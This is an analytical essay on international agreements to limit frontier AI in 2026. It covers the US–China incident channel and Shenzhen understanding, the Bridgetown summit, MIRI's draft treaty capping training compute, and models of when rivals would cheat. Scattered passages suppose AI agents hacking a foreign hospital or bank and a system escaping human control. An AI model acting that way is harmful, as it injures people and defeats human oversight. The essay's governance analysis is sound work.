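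The United States can thus restrict the use of compute outside its own territory, much as an upstream state can restrict the water its neighbours receive. This power lasts only as long as other countries need American chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, but he was defending the American restrictions at the time, so his estimate is not neutral.

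### Existing arrangements

The main arrangements between governments in late November 2026 differ widely in who takes part and what the participants promise. Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it involves | Legal force | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | China, United States | Talks on risks and benefits, and contact about serious incidents | Political | None announced |
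| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | China, United States | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Oral | None announced |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten states at signing | Joint protection of AI supply chains | Political | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | Support for control of frontier models | Political | None announced |
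| Paris Call for AI Security, 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Support for a set of principles | Political | None announced |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by the summit, with no settled list of supporters | Investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | Political | None announced |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those states | National oversight and reports to the other parties |

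### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. The talks depended on the officials who ran them, whereas a treaty would have remained in force until one side withdrew.

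The Trump administration began new talks with China on AI in 2026. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

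The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November.

Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would have to give. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might leave the matter to the company and the police, while Beijing might take the lack of a warning as a sign of a deliberate attack. The channel would help most in a case like this, but only if both governments had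 agreed beforehand that such an incident justified using it.

The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use their meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting there does not mention the channel, and no government has announced its opening.

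### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence does not mention weapons, and it records Xi's view rather than a joint decision.

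Bessent gave the American account in a television interview the next day. He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second, because a skirmish may not be a major operation and a human may have launched the drone.

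VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds takes part in the decision but has little control over it. The Lima understanding was clearer because it concerned one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons.

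According to Frudd in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump described the result more broadly, as "joint guardrails", and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what those regulations might be. The two governments have therefore agreed at most on a principle for military use, and have not agreed to restrict how their companies develop AI.

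### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains that six of them founded in December 2025.

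According to VOA, the declaration's signatories promise to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on. These promises do not limit what the signatories may build, and should let them build more by making chips and materials easier for them to obtain and harder for rivals to take.

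The group was incomplete even for this purpose, since its ten members did not include Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Membership also did not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration, but the American licence rule announced the next day covers shipments there.

When reporters asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said that the partnership was not meant to isolate any one country. Its stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

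China's objection is partly self-interested, because it wants the chips that the United States withholds, but that does not make the objection wrong. China is not free-riding on the members' restraint, since they have not agreed to restrain themselves. Its position is closer to that of Ethiopia in 1959, which was left out when other states secured a resource for themselves. But Ethiopia had a claim to water that rose in its own territory, and China has no comparable claim to chips that foreign companies design and make. China also belongs to a closed arrangement itself, since no other state has a right to join its channel with Washington.

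### Appeals from states with little compute

Countries outside these groups have tried to influence them mainly through public appeals. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions when describing Finland's part in the Bridgetown summit. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

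France led a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports President Emmanuel Macron as saying that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. As with the import bans on tuna, governments would be using access to their markets as leverage, even if they had little compute of their own. This could work for the European Union, which AI companies would not want to lose as a market. A small country making the same demand alone would have much less influence.

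Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the main week of the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. These figures don't show what governments would give up for an agreement.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Its organizers did not plan a negotiated outcome. A senior diplomat was due to represent the United States, and the organizers expected Chinese experts to attend. The agenda left out military uses of AI, the one subject on which the United States and China had reportedly just reached an understanding.

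At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks. He urged states to develop it within a year and to provide for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would cover safety tests, standards and the reporting of serious incidents across borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

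The summit's Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested that countries in a region share pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work, so that each would have at least a basic level of computing power. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres has proposed a fund for this kind of help, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the declaration names no donors. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, created their fund.

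Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the appeal. It also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan point out that neither country supported earlier important safety initiatives. Both did sign the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British-hosted summit in November 2023. That declaration recognized serious risks from frontier AI but set no limits on it.

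### What the excluded states say

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She said an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government needed a way to switch off a system it had bought, and wanted this to be a condition of purchase. She warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" and said only governments willing to regulate could rein in the concentration of power.

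Her two examples call for different remedies. A buyer can ask for an off switch in its contract, although a small buyer may not get one. A hacked bank may have bought nothing from the laboratory, so Barbados would need a liability rule that the laboratory's government was willing to enforce. Barbados would then be like a downstream state that suffers from pollution but has no jurisdiction over the factory.

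Poor countries are also less able to protect themselves. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. He warned that the risks can spread anywhere, even if developers are concentrated in a few places.

Guterres complained more broadly that power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He called it extremely dangerous that the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. On this view, an agreement between the United States and China would still leave out most of the people at risk and might not fully control the companies.

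The same governments fear missing the benefits of AI as well as suffering its harms. Xinhua reports that Mottley wanted all countries to be able to develop and try out AI themselves and to decide how they use it. A strict limit on frontier AI could reduce the risk to Barbados but also delay tools it wants, so states without compute might not all welcome one. The governments also differ from one another. The United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, and WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) describes the Emirati minister presenting the country's own family of AI models at Bridgetown.

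### Forums open to everyone and a treaty with few limits

The United Nations has two standing arrangements on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence and held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss policy. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first session, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI.

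Neither body can make rules, but the panel may notice problems that the main developers overlook. One of its members, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said that AI models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test only in English could therefore miss failures that people in Barbados or Kenya would encounter. Excluding these countries from designing tests would make the tests less accurate as well as less fair.

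The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Non-European governments, including the United States, helped negotiate it, but China did not. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and sets no limit on the size or ability of a model.

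The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's members. The requirement is based on the number of states, regardless of how much compute they have, so five small European states with no major AI developers could bring the convention into force. A similar rule let six upstream countries bring the Nile agreement into force without Egypt. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but signing alone does not bind it to the convention's rules.

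### The American case against global rules

The Trump administration accepts talks on AI but opposes international control of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. The administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

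Part of the American case concerns security. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said they were being used in cyberattacks. He argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This is a strong argument against the United States restraining itself alone, because China could then catch up. It is weaker against a limit on both countries if each could verify the other's compliance. Without reliable verification, the argument regains much of its strength, because China might cheat.

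Trump also emphasizes the economic cost, saying he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A limit on the largest models would cost the United States more than most countries, because so many of the leading companies are American, but it has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. Industrial states objected to the 1982 seabed rules on similar grounds.

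The objection is therefore largely about who makes the rules. Trump says he and Xi will work together on regulation, and his government has led the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in setting common standards for protecting technology. His government prefers to lead a forum or to deal with one other large power. That may make agreement easier, but it leaves states such as Barbados out of the decision.

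### No limit to comply with yet

None of these arrangements sets a binding limit on frontier AI for the states with most of the compute. Researchers have proposed treaties with such limits and ways to verify them, but the United States and China have not adopted any. Nobody can yet observe whether these two governments would comply with a limit, or whether companies would move elsewhere to avoid it.

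The agreements so far mostly show what governments are willing to say, and with whom. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by signing an appeal to control frontier models, so its signature does not show that it would accept a restriction that required it to give up more. If both armies already intended to keep humans in charge of major operations, an observer could not tell whether the Shenzhen understanding had changed anything.

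The incident channel may provide the first evidence of how the American and Chinese governments act. If a system from either country causes serious harm abroad and that country's government promptly warns the other, that would show some willingness to share embarrassing information. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that there was no incident, that the government didn't think the incident qualified, or that it chose to hide it.

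## Whether the findings apply to states that hold AI compute

The states that hold AI compute don't share it in the way that Egypt and Ethiopia share the Nile. Companies make AI chips and sell them across borders. In economists' terms, compute is a private good, because two users can't own the same chip and its maker can refuse to sell to a buyer.

States share the risk from what somebody may do with AI compute. If one state holds back from training a dangerous system, every state is safer, including those that carry on. An agreement among the main holders of compute could therefore let outsiders free-ride on members' restraint, but it could also deprive them of the technology, because members can deny them chips.

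### What one outsider can do

Barrett's distinction between the ways states' efforts combine helps to show how much a state outside an agreement matters, which varies from one AI danger to another.

| Danger | How states' efforts combine | What an outsider with 5% of the compute could do |
|---|---|---|
| A system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | Weakest participant | Undo everyone else's restraint, if 5% is enough to build such a system |
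| A race for military or economic advantage | Mutual restraint | Make members unwilling to hold back, if it seems to be catching up |
| Large numbers of ordinary cyberattacks and frauds | Mostly total effort | Add to the harm, roughly in proportion to the use of its models |
| No reliable method for making advanced systems safe | One best effort | Use a method that somebody else publishes, or find one itself |

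A state that produces a twentieth of the lake's pollution causes about a twentieth of the harm. In the first row of this table, the danger depends on the most capable careless project anywhere, so an outsider's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of the harm it could do. That share is also a poor measure in the second row, because members respond to what they fear an outsider will achieve.

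This reasoning depends on how serious one thinks the first danger is. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) calls for continued American leadership in AI instead of more treaties, and cites research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. McBride and Thierer were writing in January 2025, when AI systems were much weaker than in late 2026. But if they are right that the catastrophic risks are small, most of what remains is in the third row, and an agreement loses little by leaving out a few minor states.

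### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization, takes the opposite view. It expects that *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, November 2025, later revised) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles intended to stop anyone from building it, perhaps for decades.

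An Executive Council governs the agreement and acts only by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary* they may remain the only ones. The council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and updates the rules, and either state can veto that body's decisions.

The central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

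| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

This would be a very deep agreement. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times the permitted maximum of training compute, respectively. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, and better methods will make models of any given size more capable. They compare the agreement with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

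To enforce the limit, members would have to find and monitor the chips. Within 120 days, they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and could order operators to switch off any chips the inspectors could not monitor.

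The draft also restricts research on stronger general-purpose models, more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.

Only members could own or operate the chips covered by the treaty. Members could normally sell them to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the council's consensus, since a state might join, build its factories and leave. In a reply to critics who say that outsiders would race ahead, MIRI proposes further inducements and penalties. Members would share their supervised computing clusters, help poorer countries with costs, and ban imports of AI services from non-members.

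As a last resort, a member may use force against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should ordinarily try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The attack must be proportionate and end once the threat has gone.

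### Consent and force

If India stayed outside this agreement, the training ban would not bind it, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. Members would not necessarily break that rule by refusing to sell India chips. Bombing an Indian data centre would raise a different question, because the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Members promise one another not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but India would not have made that promise, and the members could not give up its rights on its behalf.

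Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. They argue that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that it could arrive too quickly for states to wait. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and only a very broad reading would count training a computer model as one. The argument depends on other governments sharing the attacker's estimate of the danger.

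They also reply that states will act against such a threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write the conditions down. An attacker would have to explain its action publicly, could not take territory, and would face a review by the Executive Council. These conditions might deter some abuses, but the council decides by consensus, so it seems the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

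Members other than those two would have little control either. They could suggest amendments, but the council's agreement would be enough to put one into effect. Industrial states would not accept rule changes by three-quarters of the members in the seabed convention, and here two states could change the rules for everyone. A member would have consented to this when it joined, perhaps under the threat of losing its chips.

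Past penalties give only limited reason to expect that penalties would work for AI. The tuna bans and the ozone treaty's trade measures worked on states that wanted to sell to the members and could comply at fairly low cost. Most countries are in a similar position on AI, because they have no large training runs to give up and access to chips is worth more to them than the right to break a limit they can't reach. A government that believes it is close to a decisive advantage would have far more to lose by complying. Penalties may therefore bring in many states quickly but fail to bring in that government, whose participation matters most.

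Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining. The treaty has done well by ordinary standards, since so few states have the weapons, but four exceptions would be too many by MIRI's standard, because a single superintelligence could be fatal. MIRI therefore proposes to deny outsiders the means to build one as well as punish attempts. A state cannot train a frontier model without chips, however determined it is, and any chips it already has will wear out.

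### Relaxing the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that caps AI training and is signed by China and the members of NATO, but not by some less capable states. He assumes the signatories can't switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

This coalition would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan or South Korea. Two of the three main suppliers of the memory that AI chips need are South Korean. The coalition would have more members than a treaty between the United States and China but would still not control the supply chain. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

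Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would have been achieved. They mostly said how a dissatisfied state could leave. He then considered several conditions for raising the ceiling on training:

- **A fixed date.** Everyone can tell when it has arrived, but it says nothing about whether AI is safe. Companies that expect the limit to lapse would spend the last year preparing for a surge.
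- **A period without serious AI accidents.** This shows how today's systems behave, which may be a poor guide to larger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.
- **Approval by experts.** They could examine the risks directly, but governments might disagree with them about which risks matter and how much risk to accept.
- **A single international AI project.** It would end the race between companies, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the limit in force by staying out.

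He recommends setting the ceiling first and settling the conditions for raising it later. During an initial five-year term, a new organization would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This delay would give researchers time to learn what a safe increase would require. However, every party, including any that would prefer the treaty to end, would have a veto over the conditions.

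A party could also leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke derives this period from the case of a state outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to train a model at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free to respond by the time the centre was finished. If they discovered the work two months late, they would be bound for two months after the centre opened.

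Four months is a fairly short notice period. Only 28% of the 86 international agreements that Finke cites had one that short or shorter. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which a departing state would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so the existence of outsiders is the main reason his treaty lets members leave.

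### Whether two rivals would join and stay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on *hardware-enabled guarantees*, use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would keep an AI agreement. The guarantees are secure processors attached to AI chips, which could prove what a chip had been used for or block a forbidden use. Either power can comply or secretly break the rules, and if one is caught, both abandon the agreement and race. The model has four variables:

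- **U(C)** is the value to each side of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. Losing is worth 0.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which is also worth 0.
- **P(W | D)** is the probability that the side that breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Neither side gains by cheating as long as

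U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheating state has more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. If violations are detected quickly, neither side gets much of a head start, and the cheating state's chance stays closer to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough.

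The same inequality applies to joining, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With their starting values, however, the leader would not join, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. The leader would join if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17%, or if the weaker side offered it concessions that raised the value of cooperation by 8%. A modest side payment could therefore be enough if the two sides agreed about the odds.

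The model has no outsiders. Suppose we add one, so that even when both powers comply, there is a 20% chance that the outsider causes a catastrophe. Cooperation is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and a power needs only a 59% chance of winning, rather than 74%, for cheating to be worthwhile. This assumes that P(doom) already includes the outsider's contribution to the danger of a race. Outsiders can weaken an agreement between two rivals even before the outsiders have built anything, because the rivals gain less from restraint.

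Aarne and Petrie point out that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than annihilation. Most governments would prefer defeat to annihilation, so they would fear a race less and be more tempted to cheat than the model's figures imply. The figures are also guesses. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%, but the model depends on what the two governments believe.

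### How quickly an outsider could catch up

Better training methods let developers get the same result from less computation. *Effective compute* accounts for both the amount of hardware and the efficiency of the methods. If an outsider starts with one-twentieth of the effective compute that the treaty permits, how soon it reaches that limit depends on how fast its effective compute grows.

| Growth in the outsider's effective compute | Time to reach the ceiling |
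|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.3 years |
| Fourfold a year | 2.2 years |
| Threefold a year (better methods, no new chips) | 2.7 years |
| 2.4-fold a year (better methods, a fifth of the chips lost each year) | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold a year (much slower improvement in methods, no new chips) | 7.4 years |

These cases are illustrations, and they measure the ceiling by what it allowed on the day the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate as the historical trend in training methods. If that trend continued, cutting off all chip supplies would delay an outsider growing fourfold a year by only about seven months. Slowing the improvement of methods would gain several years, which is why their draft restricts research as well as hardware.

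Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shorten the fourfold case from 2.2 years to about nine months.

Members could respond by lowering the limits. To keep pace with threefold progress each year, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, at which point inspectors would be looking for single chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

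A research ban is also the hardest part of the plan to enforce. A new method can be a few pages long, and a handful of people with ordinary computers may be able to discover it. McBride and Thierer warn that international limits on AI could conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. Their warning concerns limits on what AI systems can do, but it would apply at least as strongly to a ban on publishing research.

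### Smuggled chips, rented chips and open models

Outsiders catching 1% of the fish hardly matters in a fishery, but a 1% leak of AI chips could matter a great deal because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level of training in about 12 days. They would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government and many companies could afford.

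Chip smuggling is like the trade in illegally caught fish, except that the outsider wants to buy from the members' industry instead of selling to it. Members can control their own factories more easily than they can police the open sea. But chips are small and valuable, and every member would have to stop its own dealers and data-centre owners from reselling them. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, inspections and undercover operations to do this. They would also have members locate existing chips, because monitoring only new production would leave those untracked.

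An outsider may not need to own chips if it can rent them in a member's territory. The draft allows this because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips, though it suggests members could ban such rentals later. The monitoring would make rented compute safer than exported compute. Data centres outside the agreement would still offer a way around it, including for companies from member states, which could rent there too.

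A company that dislikes the rules could move its researchers, as well as its chips, to a country outside the agreement, much as a fishing company changes its vessel's flag. MIRI's draft therefore forbids citizens and companies of member states to assist banned research anywhere. The organization would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, discourage those with sensitive knowledge from visiting certain countries, and threaten those who crossed its limits with arrest. These measures would hinder a country outside the agreement, but they imply that a state may stop scientists from taking their knowledge abroad.

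By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall the copies, so the draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP to stop people from improving them. But 16 H100s, which could remain unmonitored, would reach that level in about ten weeks. Someone patient and willing to break the law could therefore exceed the limit without a declared data centre.

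### What a suppliers' group can do

Selling a technology only to buyers who accept conditions is an old idea. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. In 1992 the group agreed to require buyers other than the recognized nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors.

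The group made it harder for a buyer to play one exporter off against another, and its rules left India short of foreign reactors and uranium for decades. The rules did not stop India from building more weapons, and Pakistan obtained equipment for its own programme through a network of private dealers. The restrictions probably made weapons slower and more expensive to build, but it is hard to know how many governments would otherwise have tried to build them.

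Critics in states outside the group called it a cartel, because sellers met in private and set conditions that buyers had not negotiated. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised its members the fullest possible exchange of equipment for peaceful uses, so developing countries that had joined it felt that the exporters were adding conditions afterwards. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition, although India had never joined the treaty. To states that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to technology, the exemption looked like a favour to a large and friendly customer.

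A chip suppliers' group could be more effective than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods the nuclear group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This condition is easier to defend than one based on the state's alliances because it depends on what the state does.

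The charge of cartel behaviour would be stronger against MIRI's version. Its ban on importing outsiders' AI services is meant partly to protect the profits of companies inside the coalition, which would bear the costs of safety rules. A government outside the coalition could reasonably suspect that members were using the danger as an excuse to keep out competitors. The tuna commission and the ozone treaty addressed a similar suspicion by exempting outsiders that followed the rules. The proposed arrangement for Taiwan would do the same, but the draft doesn't offer it to outsiders in general.

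### What inspectors could see

The evidence suggests that large data centres would be easier to verify than small ones. Scher and colleagues judge how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. The power and training times below follow from their figures for the H100.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
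| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | May be quite difficult to find |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Exempt from monitoring |

Satellites can detect large buildings, power lines and waste heat. But the ceiling on training compute is so low that clusters satellites might not detect could exceed it within weeks. A higher ceiling would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models.

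Inspectors must find the chips and also tell permitted use from forbidden use. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so members could install slow cables in facilities that are only allowed to run models. Companies could still get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

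Chips that reported on themselves would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and more than a year later they knew of no significant progress. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in a thousand for tampering. This would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but less than a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100.

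McBride and Thierer think that states would have to open their models, data and code to foreign inspectors, and that states are very unlikely to agree to this. They point out that companies refused to give even the first government AI safety institutes early access. The objection applies fully to the draft's rules for medium-sized runs, which require this kind of access. It applies less to a simple ceiling, since inspectors can estimate how much computing a facility has done from its chips and electricity use without reading any code.

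The Executive Council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Most of this evidence consists of engineering estimates and comparisons with nuclear inspections, rather than trials in which one great power tried to hide chips from another.

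### Opinion on AI agreements

Finke reports that polls in the United States and Britain suggest the public might support limits on AI development, but that there is little evidence from most other countries. Both countries would probably be founding members of a coalition. Gampfer found that Americans and Indians liked climate clubs better when the clubs penalized outsiders, and people may feel the same way about AI coalitions. Such polls cannot show whether people in a country that the coalition denied chips or threatened with force would consider it legitimate.

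General support for a slowdown can also disappear when people learn what it could involve, such as inspections by a rival power, a ban on some research or the loss of a useful product. Researchers could vary these features independently in a survey, as Gampfer did with features of climate clubs. They could also vary who wrote the treaty and whether the respondent's country had a vote.

At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would welcome a slower pace of AI development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make when nobody expects an agreement, but they do fit the pattern of mutual restraint.

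### Which design features would work

A *participation threshold* suits AI well if it names the states that matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so neither power has much reason to restrain itself alone. A treaty that took effect only when both had ratified it would remove the fear of being bound alone. A rule that only counted states, like those in the Nile agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention, would not. But Scher and colleagues expect that if both powers paused, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore need a further condition, such as a minimum share of the world's chip production, and every added condition lets another state delay it.

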